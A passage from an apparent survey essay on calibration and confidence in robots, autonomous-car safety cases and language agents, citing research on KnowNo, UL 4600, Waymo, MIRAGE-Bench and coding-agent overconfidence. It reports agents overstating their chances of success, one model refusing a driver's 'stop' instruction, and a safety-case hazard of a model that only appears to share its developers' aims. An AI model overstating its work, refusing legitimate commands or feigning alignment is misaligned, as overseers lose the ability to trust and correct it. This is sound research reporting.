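The evidence from a real robot is weaker. Huang and colleagues report 151 attempts at three tasks and conclude that the confidence remained informative. One can check this with the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better.

| Task | Successes | VLAConf's Brier score | Score for always stating the task's success rate |
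|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

VLAConf did no better than the constant prediction on any task. The comparison is slightly unfair to VLAConf, because the constant prediction uses the exact success rate, which nobody knows in advance. But VLAConf could get these figures by predicting that folding a towel is harder than moving a cup, without predicting much about which attempts would fail.

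In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) trained the robot's own network, OpenVLA, to be less confident during failed attempts than at paired moments in successful attempts at the same task. On LIBERO's longer tasks, its confidence correctly ranked failures below successes 45% of the time before this training, slightly worse than chance, and 73% of the time afterward.

The training also changed how the robot moved. Its average success rate fell from 58% to 55%, though three training runs are too few to show that this was more than chance. A simpler method trained a small separate predictor on the internal features of the robot's network. It left the network unchanged, so it couldn't make the robot worse at its task. The predictor ranked 64% of pairs correctly, and the gap between the two methods could also be due to chance. Godwin did not test calibration, so a better ranking doesn't show that the stated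 confidence matches the success rate.

### Robots that ask for help

A robot that is unsure what to do can ask a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when to ask. It uses conformal prediction, which sets margins from past errors. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave might need to ask which one if there is a plastic bowl and a metal one.

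1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The software discards every option below a cut-off.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

The researchers set the cut-off using 400 practice scenarios in which people had marked the correct option. For a success target of 85%, they choose a cut-off low enough that the model gave the correct option a higher probability in about 89% of the scenarios. The extra four points are a margin in case those scenarios were unusually easy. If the cut-off is 10% and the model gives the plastic bowl 60% and the metal bowl 30%, both are above it, so the robot asks for help.

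The method guarantees that the correct option will pass the cut-off in at least 85% of new scenarios, provided they come from the same source as the practice ones. For tasks with several steps, it uses the lowest probability the model gave to a correct option at any step, so the target applies to the whole task. The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E whatever they contained, KnowNo still met its target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

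The table shows results from real robots using the original model.

| | Sorting food in several steps | Kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plan without asking | 41% | 62% |
| Correct plan with KnowNo | 76% | 87% |
| Task completed with KnowNo | 74% | 76% |
| Tasks in which the robot asked | 92% | 67% |

KnowNo met its targets for correct plans, but only by asking for help often. A simpler rule, which adds options from most to least likely until their probabilities reach a set total, planned equally well but needed help even more often, on 81% of the kitchen tasks. Some of these requests were unavoidable because many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

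In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in carrying out a plan, such as dropping the bowl. It also assumes that the language model receives a correct list of objects and that people answer the robot's questions accurately. If the camera software mistakes the metal bowl for a plastic one, the robot may have no reason to ask for help.

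The guarantee also doesn't measure how reliable the robot is when it acts without asking. It did so in 33% of the kitchen tasks, and its plan was wrong in 13% of all kitchen tasks. If every wrong plan came from the tasks in which it didn't ask, it was wrong in about 39% of those. The true figure is probably lower, because the robot's plan can also be wrong after it asks, if its question leaves out the correct option.

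KnowNo treats every mistake as equally serious, so it uses the same cut-off for putting a drink in the wrong drawer as for putting a metal bowl in a microwave. That cut-off therefore can't serve as an action threshold, which should be much lower when a mistake could start a fire.

### When the right option isn't on the list

The fifth option is for cases in which all four suggestions are wrong. If it passes the cut-off along with other options and is correct, the person tells the robot what to do instead. But it passes only if the language model gives it enough probability, and earlier research suggests that this is difficult. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that replacing the last answer in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. Even the largest model tested chose that answer too rarely.

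Conformal prediction can compensate for this bias by lowering the cut-off, but only if the correct option is missing in enough of the practice scenarios. Otherwise, a robot could fail every time the correct option is missing and still meet its target.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends the method to movements the robot may be unable to perform. The robot generates ten possible movements, and a second network predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes the outcomes in words and chooses between them and "none of the above". If several options remain, the robot asks what the person wants. If only "none" remains, it asks the person to guide its arm and learns from the correction.

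The researchers counter the bias against "none" by first having the model list what the person might have meant. For example, someone may tell the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand when all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. The model strongly favours the right-hand hole unless it first lists the possible meanings. The list brings up the possibility that the person is left-handed, and the model then gives "none" a substantial probability.

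In 20 trials with ambiguous instructions about where to put a cup, a robot using an uncalibrated version of this approach made a wrong movement in eight. With calibration and questions, it did so in two. After the robot also learned from people's corrections, its successes rose from 13 to 16, but its wrong movements rose from two to four because it no longer stopped to ask for physical help. The differences between the two calibrated versions are small enough to be due to chance.

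Other researchers have tried to make the robot ask fewer questions. *Introspective Planning* gives the language model examples of reasoning about ambiguous instructions, and *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the model to leave fewer options above the cut-off. Both methods still depend on practice scenarios that resemble the robot's later work, and Lin and colleagues consider that resemblance less plausible in tasks with many steps.

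*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) runs complete tasks with different thresholds for asking an expert and measures how often the robot succeeds. The results therefore include failures that KnowNo's guarantee leaves out, such as those caused by a poor grasp or by an early mistake that makes later steps harder.

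## Safety cases

KnowNo's guarantee holds only if the robot receives a correct list of objects. Before a machine works among people, someone has to find assumptions like this and judge the evidence for them. Engineers do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since adopted them.

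### From a top claim to evidence

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a fact, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers divide the top claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. They also look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail even if the evidence is accurate.

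A safety case cannot prove that perception errors will never cause a car to hit a pedestrian, so its claim needs a maximum rate and a set of conditions. Suppose a company claims that its car causes at most one such collision per 100 million miles within its operational design domain. If a pedestrian forces the car to react once every 1,000 miles, the car can fail in only one of every 100,000 such encounters. Engineers might allow half of that risk for missed detections, or one failure in 200,000 encounters.

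| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects pedestrians early enough to stop | Rates and durations of misses on labelled recordings, by distance, lighting and clothing | The people who labelled the recordings overlooked the same pedestrians |
| The software expects that a person may cross, whatever label it gives her | Recordings of people crossing away from crosswalks, and simulations with injected label changes | A label change erases her earlier positions |
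| Confidence is accurate near the action threshold | Calibration data for improbable objects in each kind of weather | Too few of those objects were real to measure the rate |
| The planner brakes when the risk is above the threshold | Track tests and a review of every rule that limits braking | A rule against false alarms also blocks necessary braking |
| The car stays within its operational design domain or takes a safe fallback action | Tests of how soon it notices fog, glare or a dirty sensor, and of each fallback | Whatever blinds the sensors also hides the problem |
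| The company would notice if any of this were wrong | Checks of randomly chosen moments, including uneventful ones | Staff review only the moments that the software flags |

Uber's software in Tempe discarded the woman's earlier positions and delayed braking, so two of these defeaters applied to it.

The case also needs an argument that the sub-claims cover every way a perception error could injure a pedestrian. These six don't, because they deal only with people in front of the car. They leave out accidents like the one in which Cruise's car hit a woman and then dragged her.

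### What the standards require

Carmakers use ISO 26262 for hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality. UL Solutions' *Autonomy safety and functional safety services for the automotive industry* (2024) describes the standard's subject as unintended behaviour in the absence of ISO 26262 faults. ISO 21448 applies to a detector that works as designed but misses a pedestrian in low sun.

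In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), Waymo's safety researchers draw on both standards to trace how such a hazard leads to harm. A triggering condition, such as low sun, exposes a weakness in the system, and the car then behaves dangerously, for example by driving on at full speed. Harm follows only if someone is in the way and nobody regains control in time. Engineers can intervene at any of these points.

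ISO 21448 also distinguishes an acceptance criterion from a validation target. The acceptance criterion defines when the risk is no longer unreasonable, for example when the car hits no more pedestrians than a careful human driver would. The validation target is the value a company uses to argue that it meets the criterion, such as a number of test encounters without a miss.

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that these two standards are not enough for cars that take over the whole driving task, and recommends adding others. UL 4600 covers the safety case itself. Its current edition is *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), from UL, a US standards organisation. According to its scope statement, developers have to consider misleading sensor data, biased training and test data, and inaccurate simulations. The previous edition had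 already revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking.

Under UL 4600, a developer can't dismiss a hazard just by excluding it from the operational design domain. If snow is excluded, the safety case still has to cover snow that falls unexpectedly during a trip. In UL's example, the developer argues that the car can stop in its lane and that snow is rare enough in that location for occasional stops to be acceptable.

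UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. It also excludes a human supervisor's ability to catch the system's errors, so an assessment under it would not have tested Uber's reliance on one operator or Ford's reliance on its drivers' attention.

### What Waymo and Aurora have published

Waymo has published the method behind its safety case, but not the full case. The case's top claim is that Waymo's service poses no unreasonable risk. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues divide hazards into those from the car's design (such as a blind spot), its driving, and the service around it (such as an intruder getting into a car). For each test method, Waymo must show that the pass mark is reasonable and give credible evidence that the car meets it.

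One method compares a Waymo car with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver in conflicts that other road users start. If the car braked for a phantom object and was hit by another vehicle, the car would have started the conflict, so other methods have to cover that error.

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list Waymo's twelve criteria for releasing new software, including predicted collision rates, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and improper stops. None is specifically about perception, so a false belief affects the assessment mainly through the driving it causes. A confident error that causes no harm could go unnoticed, although Waymo also simulates how some near misses might have ended.

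The paper doesn't include Waymo's targets for these criteria. A safety board weighs the twelve results together, since Waymo has no way to combine all the risks into one number. The board can also limit a release to certain conditions or cities, or cap its total mileage. A mileage cap reduces the expected number of collisions across the fleet, but it doesn't reduce the risk to a pedestrian who encounters one of the cars.

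TÜV SÜD, a testing company, has audited how Waymo manages its safety case. The auditors reviewed policies and interviewed staff, and Waymo (2025) reports that its process met an international standard and an industry guideline. The audit is good evidence that Waymo follows its process, but much weaker evidence that its cars detect pedestrians.

Aurora operates driverless trucks. According to its *Putting safety first*, it has published a framework of hundreds of claims about its organisation, operations and products. In 2026, the consultancy Edge Case reviewed the structure of Aurora's whole safety case and a sample of claims that Edge Case chose itself. It concluded that hard facts supported Aurora's claims.

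Edge Case doesn't give its sample size in the announcement. If three of 300 claims were badly flawed and an auditor checked 60 at random, the chance of missing all three would be about 51%. Aurora hired Edge Case for the audit, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says he doesn't help choose projects or influence reports.

### Independent sensors

A car with several kinds of sensor seems to have a strong safety case. If a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters, which is a fifth of the limit of one in 200,000.

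But a miss by one sensor is itself a sign that the situation is difficult, which makes a miss by the other more likely. Suppose that 1% of encounters happen in dense fog or heavy spray. Each sensor misses 5% of pedestrians then and 0.05% at other times, which still averages about one in 1,000. Even if the errors are independent within each kind of weather, the chance that both sensors miss is

$$0.99\times 0.0005^2+0.01\times 0.05^2\approx 0.000025,$$

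or one in 40,000. This is five times the limit. The table adds a third sensor with the same miss rates, such as radar.

| Number of sensors | All miss, if errors are independent | All miss, with shared bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 800,000 |

The third sensor helps, but it reduces the risk by a factor of 20, not 1,000. The correlation behind these figures is tiny. If two sensors each miss with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, both miss with probability

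$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

In the example, ρ is only 0.024. If ρ were 0.1, both sensors would miss one pedestrian in 10,000, a hundred times the rate if their errors were independent.

Measuring the joint miss rate directly would avoid this assumption. By the rule of three, however, showing that the rate is below one in 200,000 takes 600,000 encounters without a joint miss, or 600 million miles of driving at the assumed encounter rate. Measuring each sensor's miss rate separately and multiplying the results is tempting because it takes far less driving.

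The benefit also depends on how the software combines the sensors. If either one can trigger braking, the car misses fewer objects but responds to false alarms from both. If both have to agree, as Ford required for emergency braking, the car brakes for fewer phantom objects, but the one in the example misses about one pedestrian in 500.

Redundant sensors do not always prevent failures. In the Apollo tests, a tilted lidar usually caused violations even though the cameras still worked. In Tempe, extra sensors would probably not have helped, because Uber's car had detected the woman but predicted her path incorrectly.

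### Limits on the operational design domain

Keeping the car out of bad weather can help almost as much as adding a third sensor. If the company in the example avoids 95% of the encounters in fog and spray, the two sensors both miss about one pedestrian in 660,000. The bad-weather encounters that remain still account for more than four-fifths of these joint misses.

Excluding conditions only works if someone or something recognises them in time. A car that judges visibility with the same cameras it uses to see the road may fail at both tasks at once, as NHTSA suspects of Tesla's degradation alerts. Forecasts and maps, which Waymo's flood restriction relies on, are a better basis because glare on a lens doesn't affect them.

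Forecasts and maps are less useful for hazards that appear within minutes. Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after a software update, until the company stopped all freeway driving. The restriction removes the hazard while it lasts, but it also removes part of the service, so a company has a commercial reason to set loose limits.

### The fallback action

A fallback action is meant to limit harm when the other supports fail. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) has separate sections on fault detection, redundancy and reaching a minimal risk condition, which is the safe state a fallback should end in.

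The benefit depends on two things. Let d be the share of dangerous errors that the system notices in time, and s the share of those in which the fallback prevents harm. The share of the original risk that remains is

$$1-ds.$$

If the fallback succeeds 95% of the time (s = 95%), a system that detects 90% of its errors is left with 14.5% of the risk. Detecting 90% may be realistic for a loose cable or a computer failure, but a confident perception error gives the system little sign that anything is wrong. If it detects only 10% of such errors, 90.5% of the risk remains, and even a perfect fallback would leave 90%.

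A fallback can also do harm if it rests on a false belief. Cruise's car pulled over with a woman underneath because its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact.

Stopping in the lane avoids that mistake, but it can block traffic, and many cars may stop at once. In UL's snow example, stops are acceptable because they are rare. Waymo similarly compares improper stops and delays with target rates, according to Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues. An average rate would understate the danger of an event like San Francisco's power cut, since 800 stops spread over a year do far less harm than 800 in one evening. Waymo's targets, which are unpublished, might account for such clusters.

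### Criticisms and replies

People who argue that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has raised this concern about safety cases, and Favarò and colleagues responded to it in 2023. At Waymo, the people who write the safety case are not the ones who developed the tests, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. These checks should catch some errors that a test's designers overlook, but everyone involved works for Waymo and may share its interest in a release.

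UL 4600 doesn't solve that problem either. Philip Koopman, a main contributor to the standard, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that a safety case needs an independent assessor, who can work for the company making the case. The company doesn't have to publish any technical information from the case.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check a safety case. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure and then set minimum benchmarks. Waymo (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to build a case for deployment. These are good reasons not to impose one benchmark on every company yet, but neither is a reason why a company can't publish its own targets and results.

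A harder problem is that developers cannot write a sub-claim about a hazard nobody has thought of. Waymo responds by tracking how often it discovers new kinds of dangerous scenario. A standard statistical method, devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, can use such records to estimate the chance that the next dangerous encounter will be of a new kind. If a company has examined 10,000 dangerous encounters, and 20 kinds of scenario have appeared exactly once, that chance is about 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. The estimate does not measure how harmful the new kind will be, and it no longer applies when the cars move to another city or start using freeways.

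In my example of two sensors, a few joint misses can quickly refute a claim that could take years of operation to confirm. If joint misses occurred once in a million encounters, the chance of seeing three or more in 100,000 encounters would be about one in 6,500. A company that saw three should stop believing that its sensors fail independently. The best argument for safety cases is that they force engineers to state assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden, and to say which observations would prove them wrong.

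If a safety case had stated how many requests for help Waymo's remote staff could answer at once, engineers could have checked before the power cut whether that was enough for a citywide outage. Waymo monitors whether new releases perform as predicted, but outsiders can't tell which results would make it withdraw a release.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Researchers have also begun to write safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks. One published template sets out an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with dangerous cyberattacks.

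Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that these versions borrow the name of safety cases but leave out much of established practice. Their main objection is that the AI versions mostly address whether a finished model is safe to deploy, while engineers normally start a case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine's safety, for example, depends on decisions made throughout its development, and passing the final tests is only part of the evidence.

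The critics also find gaps in the reasoning. In the cyberattack template, a claim that the model poses no risk of a novel attack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. Another framework covers only harms that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, so it is unclear whether a badly specified goal is a hazard from the start or only once the expected damage reaches that level. The critics warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case only confirms a decision the developer has already made.

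Feakins and colleagues sketch their alternative as a safety case with two hazards: a model that helps someone build weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, the developer would need evidence from training, deployment and later monitoring, and would have to record the remaining risk and who accepted it.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticizes safety cases for a different reason. He argues that they make developers reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence throughout development.

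The people who draft AI safety cases don't appear to have answered the 2026 critique directly, but their earlier work contains part of a reply. Joshua Clymer and colleagues deliberately limited their framework to deployment decisions, and said developers could adapt it to decisions about further training. Others had discussed earlier stages of development and listed open problems, including which top-level claim to use.

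Lee and colleagues, who also propose templates, defend departing from tradition more fully. Traditional engineers design a system to a specification and can list many of its failures in advance, whereas AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. They often have no agreed correct answers to test the model against, so they compare it with an existing system. A company that builds on someone else's model may also find that the model has changed without notice.

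These differences justify new kinds of evidence, but not waiting until deployment to begin the safety case. Lee and colleagues also want developers to keep updating the case throughout a system's life. Some of the difficulties aren't unique to frontier AI. A car's pedestrian detector is also a trained network, and nobody can fully specify what every pedestrian looks like.

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) applied the traditional approach to language models that turn a driver's spoken instructions into control commands. They drafted a safety case for the hazard of delayed steering and tested four models on 30 commands. Some models took many seconds to answer. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels 45 metres during a three-second delay. One model refused an instruction to stop.

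The draft safety case marks several sub-claims as incomplete, including one about a safety monitor, because it is unclear how the monitor would work. A carmaker that buys a model from an AI company would have another gap in its safety case, because it controls neither the training nor the training data.

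## Measurements and incidents of language agents acting on false beliefs

A language agent's phantom objects are things it treats as real although they don't exist, such as a file it never saved, a permission nobody gave it or a passing result from a test it never ran. Its missed objects are things it was shown but ignores, such as an error message or a page that has changed. One error often leads to the other. If a backup command fails and the agent ignores the error message, it will act as if a backup existed.

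*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's belief as its internal estimate of the environment, which it updates after each action. The paper traces errors to reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication between agents. It also defines agent hallucinations as driven by overconfidence, although hallucination and overconfidence can occur separately. For example, an agent can use an invented file name while giving it only a 40% chance of being right.

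### Hallucinated actions and wrong actions

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucinated actions from ordinary mistakes. An action is hallucinated when the agent bases it on made-up or misread information about the instructions, the history of the run or the latest observation. An agent that opens the wrong menu because it doesn't know the software has made an ordinary mistake.

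In one example, an agent in a simulated company had to message two colleagues, Mike and Mark, about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it tried to open Mark's chat with a malformed command because it didn't know how the interface worked. The page clearly showed that Mike's chat was still open, but the agent assumed the switch had succeeded and sent Mark's password to Mike. The malformed command was merely wrong, while sending the password was a hallucinated action.

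To build the benchmark, the researchers ran agents in six existing test environments, including simulated websites, offices and software projects. They looked for moments when an agent was likely to hallucinate even though its input contained everything it needed to decide correctly. They saved the agent's input at those moments and had a language model, o4-mini, write variations of it. Each tested model then chose only the next action, so all of them faced the same situations. o4-mini also judged the answers, and the table shows how often it found a clear hallucination.

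| Situation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is impossible, for example because a field doesn't exist | 46% | 41% | 59% | 65% |
| A colleague asks for something the agent doesn't know | 37% | 33% | 32% | 50% |
| The last action didn't have its expected effect | 21% | 27% | 39% | 56% |
| An earlier action produced an error | 19% | 33% | 31% | 38% |
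| A pop-up appears | 15% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| All situations, including two not listed | 29% | 31% | 34% | 43% |

All four models had the most trouble with impossible goals. When a button was missing, agents often assumed it existed and tried to click it. The third and fourth rows measure missed objects, because the agent had been shown that something had gone wrong.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult moments, so these figures don't mean that agents hallucinate in a third of all their actions. The benchmark also stops after one action, so it can't show whether an agent would have noticed its mistake a step later. The judge, o4-mini, agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 160 answers, so a gap of a few points between two models may not be real. All the tested models date from 2024 or early 2025.

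### Finding the step where an error began

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find the step responsible for an agent's wrong answer, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer. The study collected 693 runs from seven kinds of agent, with an average of 7.6 steps per run. In 443 of them, the agent gave a plausible but wrong answer. In one run, the agent mixed up three regions in its first step and later passed the mistaken labels to a Python program. The first step made the final answer wrong, even if the program itself worked.

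The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the responsible step in 41% of the faulty runs, compared with 9% for random guessing. It found 64% of reasoning errors but only 15% of errors in using tools. Five commercial models found 12% of tool errors on average. Some of these errors are calls that the agent should have made but didn't, so there is no faulty command to find. Long runs were also harder, with GPT-5's accuracy falling from 40% in runs of up to five steps to 24% in runs of 11 or more.

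AgentHallu excludes every run on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed, so ordinary runs would probably be easier to diagnose. Human annotators also found diagnosis difficult, initially agreeing on the responsible step only 78% of the time. AgentHallu uses "hallucination" more broadly than MIRAGE-Bench, to cover mistakes such as arithmetic errors, so its results are not only about false beliefs.

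Better information about the environment can prevent some errors. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3. For each model, between 27% and 30% of failures began when the agent didn't gather the information it needed. These include cases where the agent was wrong about its current state, such as which folder it was working in. The researchers made the environments report changes in the agent's state explicitly, and moved some calculations and rule checks from the model to ordinary software. Together, these changes raised success rates by an average of 6.7% to 12.5% with the same models. The results don't show how much of this came from reporting the state.

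### Coding agents' estimates of their own success

None of these studies measured how sure the agents were. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with success on 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The tasks required changes to about four files on average. For each task, one agent wrote a solution, and a second agent based on the same model estimated the chance that the solution would pass the tests. The second agent could read the project's files but couldn't run any tests.

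| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Estimate after checking the solution | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

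Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 22% of the time, but it gave its finished solutions an average 77% chance of being correct. The other two models were also far too confident.

Claude's confidence fell during the work by similar amounts in successful runs (46 points) and failed ones (38 points), even though the drops look like a sensible response to difficulties. A rule that stopped runs after a large drop would therefore have stopped slightly more of the successful runs than of the failed ones.

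The models' estimates for finished solutions ranked successes above failures in only 51% to 58% of pairs, little better than guessing. Estimates made before the work were slightly better, at 53% to 64%, although that difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the model from the difficulty of the task.

Asking the agent to look for bugs lowered its confidence, sometimes for a good reason. In one task, a solution that failed had added a field to a list in OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. An ordinary reviewer found the solution plausible and gave it an 85% chance of working. The agent looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out of the response, and gave it 25%.

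For GPT, however, looking for bugs lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount. Rescaling its ordinary estimates with Platt scaling reduced the calibration error further, to 1%, from 30% after the search for bugs, but rescaling doesn't help tell good solutions from bad ones. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failed solutions, though the evidence is weak because each model had fewer than 30 successes.

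The effect on decisions could still be substantial. Across the three models, 72% of failed solutions were rated at 70% or higher after ordinary checking, and 45% were after a search for bugs. At the average success rate of 28%, a company that accepted every solution with such a rating would accept about 52 faulty solutions out of every 100 it received, or about 32 after a search for bugs. The search raised the cost of each check from $0.23 to $0.52.

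### Search tools and code tools

Real coding agents can usually run tests, which might make their estimates more accurate. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that a tool's effect on confidence depends on what the tool returns. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, a search tool for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The table shows the model's average stated confidence, with and without each tool, on questions it got wrong.

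| Questions | Tool | Confidence without tool | With tool, untrained | With tool, after training to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Python | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Python | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Xuan and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A search nearly always returns something, and a passage that shares words with the question can look like support for a wrong answer. Code can fail with an error message, which shows something is wrong. But a program with a logical mistake may still run without an error, and the model remained almost 90% confident in wrong answers even when it used Python.

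The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject, because the model used search only for factual questions and Python only for mathematics. Search also made the model right more often, and its accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 16% to 43% after training. If the model had been about 88% confident in all its answers without search, its confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by 72 points. With search, its calibration error was 53 points. So search probably improved the model's calibration overall, even though it made the model more confident in its wrong answers.

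### Confidence late in a run

A single estimate can also hide how confidence changes during a task. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed. The agents had up to six steps to answer questions that required several searches, or up to 50 steps to do simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. The table shows the difference between the agents' stated confidence and their success rate.

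| Model and task | Success rate | Difference early in the run | Difference late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 66% | −10 points | +29 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 72% | +25 points | +61 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | 51% | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, household tasks | 32% | +30 points | +83 points |

All four models became more overconfident towards the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only commercial model, was more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions but worse calibrated. Gemini's late figure is uncertain because it comes from only 13 estimates. For Qwen2.5-32B, the early and late errors partly cancel, so its overall calibration error of 12.5% understates how unreliable it was when it mattered most.

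Confidence estimates made late in a run come only from runs that haven't finished, many of which are going badly. Qwen2.5-32B was right 77% of the time when it answered in three steps, but only 13% of the time when it reached the six-step limit. Its confidence didn't fall enough to match the drop in accuracy.

A simple formula based only on the number of steps the agent had taken predicted success on household tasks better than the agent's own stated confidence. On the questions, Gemini's confidence ranked runs better than the formula did, but its probabilities were much less accurate. An uncertainty method should therefore outperform such a formula before anyone relies on it.

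ALFWorld has a built-in planner that calculates the distance to the goal, so the researchers could find the first step that took an agent further from it. The two smaller models stated about 85% confidence in those steps. On average they were underconfident about single steps, so a habit of giving high numbers doesn't explain this result. After such an error, no more than 10% of runs succeeded.

### Training agents to predict failure

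Developers can reward an agent for accurate confidence during training. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B. At each step, the agent states a probability c that it will complete the task. The reward uses the Brier score, with an outcome Y of 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$1-(c-Y)^2.$$

An agent earns the most on average by stating the true probability. If a task has a 30% chance of success, stating 90% earns an average of 0.43, while stating 30% earns 0.79.

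Training reduced the agent's calibration error on household tasks from 42% to less than 12% without lowering its success rate. The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and was worse at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Its confidence is therefore more useful for deciding whether to start a task than when to stop.

In recordings of three kinds of task, the trained agent ranked successes above failures in 68% to 85% of pairs, up from near chance before training. A formula that used only the number of steps and the length of the agent's output reached 79% to 86%, and matched or beat the agent on two of the three. After Hathidara removed the influence of both factors, the agent's rankings still had some predictive power, which was not true before training.

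A reward for calibration can make an agent worse at its task if it is badly designed. Xuan and colleagues tested a reward that gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error in confidence. Suppose the agent has a probability p of being right and states it honestly. Its expected reward is

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2.$$

Improving from 10% to 20% accuracy adds only 0.03 to the reward, so the reward does little to encourage improvement on difficult questions. In the experiment, calibration error on Natural Questions fell from 53% to 9%, but accuracy also fell, from 43% to 22%.

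Their alternative gives every right answer at least one point, plus a bonus for confidence, and gives wrong answers a penalty that grows with confidence. If the bonus and the penalty have the same weight β, the expected reward becomes

$$p+\beta p^2.$$

The same improvement now adds at least 0.10. With this reward, accuracy rose slightly to 46% and calibration error fell to 30%, which is still large. The researchers tested the method only on models with three to seven billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial ones.

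### Asking about unclear requests

Most of these experiments measure what an agent states, not whether it acts on its doubts. Matsnev (2026) measured both in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*. An agent's confidence can be low because the task is difficult or because the request is vague, and only a vague request calls for a question to the user. Matsnev therefore asked agents for two numbers: their confidence in the next action and how much of the request was unclear, from 0 to 1. If the second number was 0.5 or more, the agent had to ask the user a question.

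The method uses only a prompt, so it works with commercial models. Matsnev tested it on household and shopping tasks after removing details, such as the object to move or the colour of a shirt, from half of the requests.

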